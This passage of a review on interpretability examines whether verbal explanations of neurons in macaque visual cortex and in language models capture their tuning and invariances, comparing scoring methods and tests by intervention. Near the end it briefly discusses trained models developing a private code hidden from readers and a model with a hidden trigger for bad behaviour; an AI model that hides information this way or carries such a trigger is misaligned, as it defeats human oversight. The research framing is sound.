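| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The two generators worked equally well only in inferotemporal cortex. In the 61 inferotemporal sessions where both searches succeeded, the final images from each generator averaged 82% of the site's highest response. In V4, the texture-like images reached 90% and the object-like images 78%. The finding that very different images produce similar responses therefore applies mainly to the inferotemporal sites.

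At one of these sites, the texture-like search ended on a brown curved surface, and the object-like search ended on something like a bird standing on grass. Both sets of images evoked comparable firing rates. Wang and Ponce think the site responded to a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in one image and appears almost alone in the other. Someone who saw only the second search might have called the unit a bird detector. The obvious description of a BigGAN image may fit the generator's training data better than it fits the neuron.

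### Shared motifs or several meanings

Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for such pairs. The site may respond to a small pattern that both images contain, or it may be polysemantic. They favour the first explanation. If they are right, many apparently puzzling neurons have a simpler description than their preferred images suggest.

For each search, a map showed which parts of the image best predicted the response. Maps from the two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. This suggests that both searches relied on the same region of the image. But a site's receptive field stays in the same place during both searches, which could produce such a correlation even if the patterns in that region were unrelated.

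They also compared the images themselves, using the activations of a robust ResNet50. The average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for pairs from different sites. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of the standard deviation in either group. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random same-site pair would be more similar than a random different-site pair about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For images they had re-synthesised to emphasise the important features, the averages were 0.539 and 0.521, and the same-site pair would be more similar about 57% of the time.

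The difference could be small even if the explanation is right. If the shared pattern fills a tenth of the picture, a measure of the whole picture will mostly reflect the other nine tenths. In a further comparison, same-site pairs tended to be similar in concentrated patches, as one would expect from a local pattern. But these results are averages, so they could also come from a mixture of sites, some with a shared pattern and others with unrelated preferences. Most of the recordings also came from clusters of cells, where one cell could prefer the texture-like image and its neighbour the object-like one.

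Averaging the response over time hides another difference. In inferotemporal cortex, texture-like images evoked stronger responses than object-like images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, but object-like images evoked stronger responses from about 110 milliseconds. Two images can therefore lie on the same level set for average firing rate but on different level sets for the rate at a particular moment. Images that evoked responses with similar time courses also tended to look more alike (correlation −0.29 between the difference in time course and the similarity of the images), whereas the difference in average rate did not predict similarity. Wang and Ponce accept that some sites may still encode unrelated things in certain time windows.

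The idea of a shared local pattern is plausible and fits the bird example well, but the evidence for it across the population is weak. A more direct test would show the bird's neck without the bird, and the bird with its neck replaced. If most of the response remained for the first image but disappeared for the second, the case for a local feature would be much stronger.

### Equal steps in many directions

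Another experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring unusual tolerance in living neurons. After a search with BigGAN, the researchers moved away from the final image along 10 to 20 perpendicular axes. They sized the steps so that the image changed by a similar visible amount along each axis, which avoids comparing hue with texture in arbitrary units. They tested about 1,090 axes in four monkeys.

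When the preceding search had raised the firing rate strongly, 342 of 660 axes had a significant effect on the response. The other 48% are possible invariances, but the researchers showed each image only five to seven times, and noise could easily hide a moderate drop. After weaker searches, only 103 of 436 axes had a significant effect, probably more because weak responses are hard to measure than because the cells were exceptionally tolerant.

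These recordings could help distinguish between the explanations for missing names. According to Wang and Ponce, the axes that change BigGAN's images the most usually correspond to changes people can interpret, while the others are less meaningful. With more repetitions, one could ask people to describe the change along each axis and compare their answers with the neuron's tolerance. If neurons tolerated named and unnamed changes equally well, the shortage of names would be due more to our vocabulary than to the neurons.

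## Writing a neuron's preferences as sentences

A verbal explanation can describe what the images that strongly drive a unit have in common without describing every path through a level set, most of which may lack a name. The best evidence that ordinary language can do this comes from 643 neurons in macaque V1 and V4. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write a description of each neuron, turn it back into pictures and predict the neuron's response to them. The pictures usually had the intended effect on the digital twins, the models that predicted the responses. It is less clear whether the descriptions also captured the neurons' invariances.

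### Descriptions without a fixed vocabulary

Early automatic methods chose a unit's label from a fixed list of objects, materials and colours. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with free text in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their system, MILAN, describes a unit in an artificial vision network from the 15 images that activate it most, with the most active regions highlighted. To train it, they took 20,000 units from seven networks and asked three people per unit to describe what the highlighted regions had in common.

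The likeliest phrase for a set of images is often a vague one. MILAN therefore scores a description d of an image set E by

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d),

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would write d for these images, and p(d) is the probability that they would write it for any unit at all. Suppose the probabilities for these images are 0.2 for "animals" and 0.1 for "grass near animals", but 0.1 and 0.0001 for units in general. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.15 and "grass near animals" scores −0.46, so the more specific phrase wins.

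MILAN still made mistakes. It described a unit that responds to sea life as "similar color patterns", and its description of a polysemantic unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. But the descriptions were good enough to be useful. One network had learned to rely on written labels because half of its training pictures had the correct label in a corner. Deleting 13 units that MILAN had linked to text raised the network's accuracy on pictures with randomly chosen labels by 4.9 percentage points.

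Hernandez and colleagues checked the wording of the descriptions by comparing it with what people had written about the same images. Lad and colleagues set out to test whether a unit would also respond to a new image that fits its description, which agreement with people's wording does not show.

### Why suppression belongs in the description

MILAN's 15 images all come from the top of a unit's response range. For many cortical neurons, this would leave out the images that push their responses below a raised baseline.

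Karantzas and colleagues sorted neurons by the skewness of their responses to 1.2 million photographs. Skewness is high for a neuron that responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few. They called neurons with a skewness below 2 "non-sparse", though the values have no natural break at 2. For each non-sparse neuron, they used the twin to find the most exciting and the most suppressing images. The suppressing images resembled one another about as much as the exciting ones did, but in simulated complex cells, the least effective images had nothing obvious in common.

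They then measured how similar each of about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes was to the image that most excited a neuron and to the image that most suppressed it. In non-sparse V4 neurons, these two similarities together explained 23% of the variance in the predicted response, compared with 4% when using random images in place of both. Replacing only one image also made the predictions significantly worse.

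A description of only a neuron's preferred feature can lead to wrong predictions of its firing rate. For example, a simplified neuron might have a firing rate of 20 + 30p − 15q, where p is an image's similarity to the preferred feature and q its similarity to the suppressing one, both from 0 to 1. An image with p = 0.4 and q = 0.8 evokes a rate of 20, the same as an image that resembles neither feature, because suppression cancels excitation. The two images are therefore in the same level set, but someone who knew only about the preferred feature would expect the first to evoke a rate of 32.

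A neuron's preferred feature also does not reveal its suppressing one. Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relation between the two, and Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) saw none in their own V4 recordings, reported in *A Tale of Two Tails*. To test the suppressing images on living neurons, Gondur and colleagues used a model to choose the ten most exciting and ten most suppressing of 500,000 photographs for each neuron, then showed these to the monkey. For a typical neuron, the median response to the exciting images was higher than 98.5% of responses to random photographs, while the median response to the suppressing images was higher than only 5.5%. The suppressing images also evoked less firing than a blank grey screen, so they reduced the neuron's firing rather than merely failing to excite it.

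### From photographs to a description and back

Lad and colleagues worked with digital twins built from the same recordings as those of Karantzas and colleagues. For each neuron, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The twin predicts responses to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training vision networks. The researchers keep the 15 most exciting photographs and, if the neuron is non-sparse, the 15 most suppressing ones.
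2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles both images and text, writes a paragraph about each photograph, with enough detail for someone to redraw it.
3. Working only from these paragraphs, Gemini writes a short description of what excites the neuron, and another of what suppresses it. The instructions ask for the feature itself, its size, position and colours, and the properties that can vary without much effect on the response.
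4. Gemini turns each description into 15 requests for new pictures, and Imagen 4.0, a Google program that draws pictures from text, produces one picture per request.
5. The twin predicts the response to many versions of each picture, with different rotations, small shifts and small changes of size. The researchers keep the version with the strongest effect.

Lad and colleagues used text in the second step because current models are poor at comparing many pictures at once, especially when the common element is an angle or a contour, but good at comparing many texts. To check the paragraphs, they had Imagen redraw the photographs from them. The redrawn pictures resembled the originals much more than they resembled random photographs. This is some evidence that the paragraphs are accurate, but it doesn't show that they kept the details a neuron responds to.

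Gemini gets one attempt per neuron and no feedback from the twin. The descriptions of V1 neurons mention edges, stripe widths and whether the feature is lighter or darker than its background. Those of V4 neurons combine shape, colour and texture. For example, one V4 neuron responds to a prominent eye-like feature with strong contrast.

### How often the pictures worked

A description passes if its best picture produces a response in the extreme part of the neuron's range across the 1.2 million photographs. As a baseline, Lad and colleagues ran the same search over rotation, position and size on random photographs.

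| Area and intended effect | Neurons | Part of the range | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | 205 | Highest 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excite | 205 | Highest 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppress | 166 | Lowest 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppress | 166 | Lowest 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, excite | 438 | Highest 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, excite | 438 | Highest 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
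| V1, suppress | 343 | Lowest 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppress | 343 | Lowest 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V4, verbal descriptions worked about equally well for excitation and suppression. In V1, descriptions of suppression tended either to work very well or to fail. Nearly half reached the lowest 1% of the range, but relaxing the threshold to the lowest 10% raised the success rate only to 59.5%, compared with 43.8% for random photographs.

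Lad and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the failures in V1. One is that an image can fail to match a neuron's preference in many ways, and a single description may not cover them all. This fits the simulated complex cells, but Karantzas and colleagues found that the suppressing images of most real V1 neurons did have something in common. Words and generated pictures may also be too imprecise about angles and stripe widths. But by Lad and colleagues' own reasoning, imprecision should harm excitation more, because fewer images strongly excite a neuron than suppress it. The results showed the opposite, and the cause is still unknown.

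The success with excitation in V1 is also partly due to the spatial search. Imagen cannot draw stripes specifically at the angle a given neuron prefers, so the search tries rotations through the full circle. A description can therefore be wrong about the angle, the best-known preference of a V1 neuron, and still pass.

### What it takes to pass

Being in the highest 5% is a loose requirement, since 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs meet it. Consider a neuron whose responses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has a skewness of 2. The threshold for the highest 5% is ln 20, or 3.0, and for the highest 1% it is ln 100, or 4.6. The 15 most exciting photographs would have responses above about ln 80,000, or 11.3. A picture could pass the 5% threshold with 27% of the response to those photographs, and the 1% threshold with 41%. In their search for invariances in mouse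 V1, Ding and colleagues required images to produce 85% of their twins' response to the preferred image. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their test is weaker than matching the original photographs, and they did not make that comparison.

The baseline is also easier to beat than it should be. Each description gets 15 pictures, and only the best one counts. If each random photograph has a 5% chance of landing in the highest 5%, the best of 15 will do so with probability

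1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%,

even before any spatial search. The reported 8.8% cannot therefore be a best of 15. For the highest 1%, the same calculation gives 14%, compared with 84.4% for the pictures from descriptions in V4. The descriptions clearly convey something about the neurons, but we don't know how large their advantage would be if random photographs had the same number of chances. Lad and colleagues also plot median percentiles for V4, which suggest that the success did not depend on one lucky picture per neuron.

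### Do similar neurons get similar descriptions?

A second analysis avoids thresholds by comparing neurons with each other. Lad and colleagues represented each neuron by the average activity pattern that its most exciting photographs evoke across all the twins in the same area. Two neurons are similar if their patterns correlate. They then repeated the calculation with the pictures generated from the descriptions. If the descriptions preserve what distinguishes the neurons, pairs that are similar when compared using the photographs should also be similar when compared using the generated pictures.

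Across all pairs of neurons, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. Shuffling the neurons' labels almost never produced a correlation above 0.03. Writing the neurons' preferences as sentences thus partly preserves the similarities between them, but the two sets share only 24% of their variance in V4 and 6% in V1.

Repeating the comparison at earlier stages shows where the information gets lost. Each number below is the correlation with the similarities based on neural activity.

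| What represents each neuron | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its exciting photographs, as encoded by a vision network | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| The detailed paragraphs about those photographs | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| The short description of the neuron | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Responses to the pictures generated from the description | 0.25 | 0.49 |

In V1, the match to neural similarities drops most when Gemini condenses 15 paragraphs into one description. In V4, the short description does as well as the paragraphs. The paragraphs match the neural similarities better in V1 than in V4. Lad and colleagues suggest that the weaker result in V1 may reflect a limit of what language can express, but these numbers are at least as strong evidence of a problem with summarising. Fifteen long paragraphs can preserve differences between V1 neurons that a short description loses.

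### How far to trust the twins

No monkey saw the generated pictures, so every success in the table is a twin's prediction. Good evidence supports such predictions near the top of the response range. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, recorded from V4, trained twins, synthesised preferred images and showed them to the same monkey on the same day. For 55 neurons, the predicted and recorded responses to these images and to selected photographs had an average correlation of 0.61, as high as for ordinary test photographs. The preferred images also drove the neurons more strongly than the most effective photographs the model picked from a set of 5,000. But these were the best-predicted neurons in each session, and the images came directly from the twin rather than from a verbal description.

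Lad and colleagues' V4 results also cover only the 205 neurons with an accurate twin, out of 394 recorded. The 96.1% is therefore 197 neurons, or half of those recorded. A reviewer of the study by Karantzas and colleagues, which applied the same cut-off, thought that leaving out half the neurons cast doubt on its V4 findings. Karantzas and colleagues replied that V4 tuning is more complex and that the twins lack information about the surroundings of the image and the images shown before it. They considered the neurons that passed reliable enough for their purpose. The selection matters more for a claim about how many neurons language can describe, because if complex tuning makes a neuron harder both to predict and to describe, the neurons left out would have a lower success rate.

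Lad and colleagues themselves raise another concern, which is shared training data. The photographs come from ImageNet, the core of the V4 twins is a ResNet50 trained to classify images, and the data behind Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with ImageNet. A feature that is common in such photographs may be easy for Gemini to describe, for Imagen to draw and for the twin to detect, regardless of how the real neuron responds. Lad and colleagues answer that random photographs pass through the same twin and do much worse, but those photographs did not pass through Gemini and Imagen.

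Pictures generated from another neuron's description would make a better baseline. Karantzas and colleagues found that the photographs that most excite one neuron are unusually likely to excite others in the same area. Some generated pictures may therefore excite many neurons, and only a comparison of matched and mismatched descriptions would show how specific each description is to its neuron.

### A verified peak is not a verified invariance

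Even if living neurons responded just as the twins predict, the test would provide little evidence about the invariances in the descriptions. Suppose a neuron is described as responding to a dark disc on a background of any colour. Imagen generates 15 pictures, five each with white, green and blue backgrounds, and the neuron responds at 100 to the white ones and at 30 to the rest. The best picture passes the test easily, even though the neuron's response depends on the background colour.

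The claim that a neuron prefers some feature needs only some pictures with a strong response, so it makes sense to look at the maximum of f(I₁), …, f(I₁₅). An invariance is a claim about every picture in the permitted range. To check it, one has to look at the lowest response, for example by requiring

min f(Iᵢ) / f(I₀) ≥ 0.85,

where I₀ is the picture before any change. In the example this ratio is 0.3. Keeping only the best picture throws away exactly the responses that could refute the claim.

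The instructions for making the pictures also limit what the pictures can test. Gemini must follow the claimed invariances but keep the colours of the feature and its background as described, and if the description gives a range of sizes, it must use the smallest. For the neuron with the eye-like feature, the description identified the feature correctly, but the pictures did not fully capture the neuron's tolerance of different background colours. The pictures still evoked extreme responses, so this omission did not count against the description, and a description that mentioned no invariances could also have passed.

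There are also reasons to doubt some of the claimed invariances before testing them. Gemini infers them from differences among the 15 photographs. If some show a dark eye on pale skin and others a pale eye on dark fur, it may list both colours as invariances. But the neuron might depend on the contrast between them and barely respond to a dark eye on dark fur. The instructions also contain an example answer, in which a neuron is invariant to an object's identity, texture, precise hue, lighting and background details. Some descriptions may list similar invariances partly because the example does, though nobody has checked how often this happens.

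### How to test the invariances

A direct test would start by writing each claimed invariance as a specific change with a range, before anyone looks at the responses. For the eye-like neuron, the claim might be that the background can have any hue. The experimenter would choose several pictures that strongly excite the neuron and find the best position, angle and size for each. These settings would stay fixed as the hue changed, because searching again for each hue could hide a drop in the response.

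Next, the experimenter would change only the background hue, trying eight hues for example, while holding brightness and contrast constant. For each picture, they would report the lowest response as a fraction of the original, because an average could hide a single hue that silences the neuron. They would also report the share of hues that kept at least 85% of the original response.

For comparison, the experimenter should make a change that the description says matters, such as removing the bright highlight from the eye, and that alters the picture about as much as changing the background does. If the neuron tolerated both changes equally well, its tolerance of new backgrounds would not be special, and the description would be wrong about the highlight. The experimenter should also test claimed invariances in combination, since a neuron may tolerate a new background and a new texture separately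 but not together.

Rendered scenes suit this test because the experimenter can change one property without changing the others. Karantzas and colleagues have produced 200,000 of them, each with one of ten simple objects. The textures of the object and the background are chosen separately, and position, orientation, size and lighting also vary. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes a similar approach to V4 twins, using flat shapes and textures at several rotations and solid objects lit from different directions. Neither set was made to check verbal explanations, and testing the eye-like neuron would require adding a suitable object, such as a glossy sphere with a highlight.

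So far the test can detect only false claims. To find invariances that a description omits, one could use a search like Ding and colleagues' to find varied images that all excite the twin, then check whether the description rules any of them out. For instance, if the twin responded strongly to an eye on a bright green background, a description limited to brown backgrounds would be too narrow.

Researchers could then test the most important comparisons in a living animal, following the same-day procedure of Willeke and colleagues. Testing three claimed invariances for each of six neurons, at eight levels with 20 repetitions, would take 2,880 presentations. In their experiment, a trial with 15 images lasted about 3.3 seconds including the pause, so the 192 trials needed would take less than 11 minutes if the monkey kept its eyes on the target throughout. Even with several starting pictures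 and a comparison change for each, the test would fit into a normal recording session.

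## Scoring a verbal explanation

Testing claimed invariances one at a time is practical for a handful of neurons. Researchers with thousands or millions of explanations need a single score for each, so they usually run a simpler test of whether the unit fires on inputs that fit the explanation and not on others. Most of the scoring methods come from work on language models, but the same arithmetic applies to images. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

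### Two labels for one unit

Suppose a unit fires on 50 of 1,000 images. The label "spotted animals" fits 20 images, and the unit fires on all 20. The label "animals" fits 300, and the unit fires on 45. *Precision* is the share of a label's images that the unit fires on. *Recall* is the share of the unit's 50 images that fit the label.

Two common scores are F1 and balanced accuracy. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of silent images that the label correctly leaves out. The label "Animals" leaves out 695 of the 950 silent images, or 73%, and has a recall of 90%, so its balanced accuracy is 82%.

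| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spotted animals" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 97% |
| "Animals" | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 74% |
| A label that fits nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 95% |

"Spotted animals" scores higher on F1, and "animals" scores higher on balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the label sorts correctly, is misleading here. The unit doesn't respond to 95% of the images, so a label that matches no images is 95% accurate.

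Neither label is right, and which is more useful depends on the purpose. Every picture that fits "spotted animals" excites the unit, so that label is better for finding such pictures. For deciding which pictures can safely be ignored, "animals" is more useful because it misses only five of the images that make the unit fire.

Mistakes about invariances lower precision or recall. If a neuron responds to a dark disc only on a white background and the description is "a dark disc on a background of any colour", the description fits images on which the neuron doesn't fire, so precision falls. If a neuron responds to eyes on any background and the description is "an eye on brown fur", the description excludes images on which the neuron fires, so recall falls. These mistakes affect the score only if the test images include the relevant cases.

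### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced a method called simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Such models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and a neuron has an activation at every token. GPT-4 first wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on the excerpts that activated it most. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a set of excerpts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 1 and 5 score perfectly against real activations of 0, 2 and 10.

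Simulation takes a lot of compute because a language model must predict the feature's activation at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with yes-or-no questions about SAE features. In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and a 32-token excerpt, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

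Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might fire on the word "the" only in legal documents, but be explained as "the word 'the'". This explanation does well in fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but fails in detection because nearly every excerpt contains "the" and the explanation gives no basis for rejecting any of them.

With the open model Llama 70B as the scorer, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two forms of simulation. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations matched the excerpts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), ahead of simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

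A yes-or-no test of whether a unit fires suits SAE features, which are exactly zero on most inputs. It works less well for non-sparse visual neurons, because a threshold for "firing" would ignore the inputs that suppress them.

Scores also depend on which excerpts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the most activating excerpts were concise and specific, but worked less well on excerpts that activated the feature weakly. Explanations written from the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad. A researcher who tests only on the strongest excerpts won't notice when an explanation works poorly on weaker ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that such pipeline choices "dominate" the variance in scores.

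The layout of a test can give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The strongest activation is usually near the centre of a stored excerpt, so the position of the marks is a clue to the answer. A simple rule based on the structure of the excerpts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the explanation, while language models that had read the explanation reached 0.838. In the few cases where the clue pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they probably did not rely on it. But a test that can be passed without the explanation is a poor measure of how good the explanation is. Simulation scores on excerpts cut at random positions did depend on the explanation, with an average correlation of 0.331 for the real explanations and 0.013 for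 shuffled ones.

### Errors in well-scored explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 explanations with the highest simulation scores. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had a score of at least 0.8, and the team sampled 300 of these. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and recorded whether the neuron fired on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and checked whether those words fit the explanation.

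Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, simulation scores and F1 scores were nearly uncorrelated (−0.1).

The discrepancy comes from how Bills and colleagues chose the test excerpts. They scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

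Vague wording also makes explanations hard to score. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", so computing precision requires deciding whether lasagne counts. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for explanations. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes feature descriptions in a structured language and scores them with detection and fuzzing. A formal language makes it clearer what an explanation covers, but it doesn't help if nobody has a term for the pattern.

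### Which formulas pass a basic check

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 existing methods for evaluating explanations, some for vision and some for language, fit a common framework. Each method compares two lists of numbers, one giving the unit's response to each input and the other giving how well each input fits the explanation. The second list may come from human raters, a labelled dataset or a language model. The methods differ mainly in the formula that compares the lists, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas.

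Two tests check a scoring formula by damaging a label that matches a unit well. The *missing labels test* removes a random half of the inputs the label covers, which makes it too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. Any sensible formula should give the damaged label a lower score. A drop counted only if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a formula passed if its score dropped in more than 90% of cases in every version of the tests.

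Rarely active units cause most of the failures. If a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 images and a label fits exactly those 10, adding ten random images to the label halves its precision and lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a drop to count, because the label still correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 silent images.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the formulas on units with known functions, such as the final-layer units that each represent a category. For each formula, they scored every pairing of unit and candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect. The table shows some of the results, and its middle columns give the share of real units for which the score dropped.

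| Formula | Drop after removing half the labels | Drop after adding random labels | Ranking of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only five formulas passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either, and it always ranks labels in the same order as F1. Passing is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues still have reservations about cosine similarity because it is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

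The last row of the table explains what Huang and colleagues found. Half the inputs in that row are those that activate the unit most, as in the original simulation scores. This makes correlation behave more like recall, which cannot detect a label that is too broad. Many studies with human raters have the same weakness because they show people only the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits, which measures only recall. They do this mostly because measuring precision requires labels for images that don't activate the unit, and those labels are expensive to collect.

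Detection has a similar bias. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations using 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts each, and with such an even split, plain accuracy estimates balanced accuracy. In the example with animals, "spotted animals" would get about 140 of 200 right and "animals" about 163, so the broader label would score higher. The bias can be extreme for very rare features. Suppose a feature is active in one excerpt in 10,000, and its explanation fits all of those excerpts plus 1% of the others. The explanation would score about 99.5% in detection, although the feature is active in only about 1% of the excerpts that fit. Paulo and colleagues accept that the choice of non-activating excerpts needs more work.

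Tests that generate new inputs from an explanation, as Lad and colleagues did with pictures, usually have the opposite bias, towards labels that are too narrow.

### Units with no single correct text

Another way to score an explanation is to compare it with a description that people wrote for the same unit, as Hernandez and colleagues did in developing MILAN. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is unreliable because it assumes that each unit has one correct description and that researchers can find it. They doubt this holds for many real units, because some are polysemantic and others respond to "non-verbal concepts like specific graphical patterns".

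The framework requires only a list showing how well each input fits the proposed concept, not a description in words. A person could produce this list by judging whether each new image resembles a set of examples. A recognisable pattern without a name can therefore be scored with the same formula as a phrase. If the example images score better than the phrase, that would be good evidence that the phrase has left something out.

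Even an established label can leave out a lot. Neuroscientists call some neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex "face cells" because they respond more to faces than to other objects. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, measured how these neurons responded to hundreds of objects that were not faces. The responses were graded, and they predicted how strongly a neuron preferred faces. A neuron's different responses to clocks, apples and chairs therefore carried information about its tuning that the word "face" does not convey.

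A label can score well even when it leaves out large differences in a neuron's responses. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 and 90 spikes per second to two faces, 40 to a clock, 30 to an apple and 5 to a chair. If anything above 50 counts as firing, the label "face" has an F1 score of 1. Its correlation with the actual firing rates is still 0.95. But someone who relied on the label would expect the same response to the clock and the chair, when the response to the clock is eight times as large.

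Vinken and colleagues favour a domain-general account, in which a face cell's response measures how far any image lies along one direction in a space of visual features. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* tests this account by estimating each cell's preferred direction twice, once from faces and once from other objects. If the account were complete, the two directions would match, but they were uncorrelated. The face direction matched the object direction at first, then switched about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. So responses to other objects belong in the description of a face cell, but they don't predict how it distinguishes one face from another. An accurate explanation would probably have to describe both kinds of tuning and when each applies.

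### Tests by intervention

All these scores concern what makes a unit fire and don't show how its activity affects the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues tested for such effects by swapping activations between two inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", a language model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

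They tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations. On most tasks this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. Choosing the neurons whose activations best matched the relevant words worked much better, but it still took hundreds of neurons. They found no task where changing a single neuron was enough. A neuron may therefore be a poor place to intervene even if there is a good explanation of what it responds to.

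A unit's effects may be easy to describe even when the inputs that activate it are not. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes a language model produce words related to reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To score explanations of a feature's effects, they strengthened the feature while the model was writing, then measured how much more probability a second model assigned to the explanation when given the resulting text than when given ordinary output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure.

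Very strong interventions can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to describe but not informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

### From activation to text and back

A newer method explains a whole activation, the list of numbers in one layer at one token, instead of explaining each unit separately. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models to translate an activation into English and back. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives the activation h and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only this text and estimates the activation as ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study.

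The training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts with smaller errors more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

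1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. For three versions of Anthropic's model Claude, the method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Two constraints now prevent this. Before the main training, both models learn from summaries of ordinary text, which another version of Claude writes without seeing any activations. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the first stage.

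To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get worse during training.

The score of 0.6 to 0.8 may understate how much of a model's internal state can be put into words, because the missing part may be what this verbalizer failed to express, and more training raised the score. The part it recovers may not be nameable in a few ordinary words, since the texts are long and the reader is a specially trained network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it possible that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe although other methods can detect it.

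The method's text for an activation describes the state of a layer at one moment, whereas an explanation of a unit's tuning has to hold for every input.

### Identifying a state and describing it

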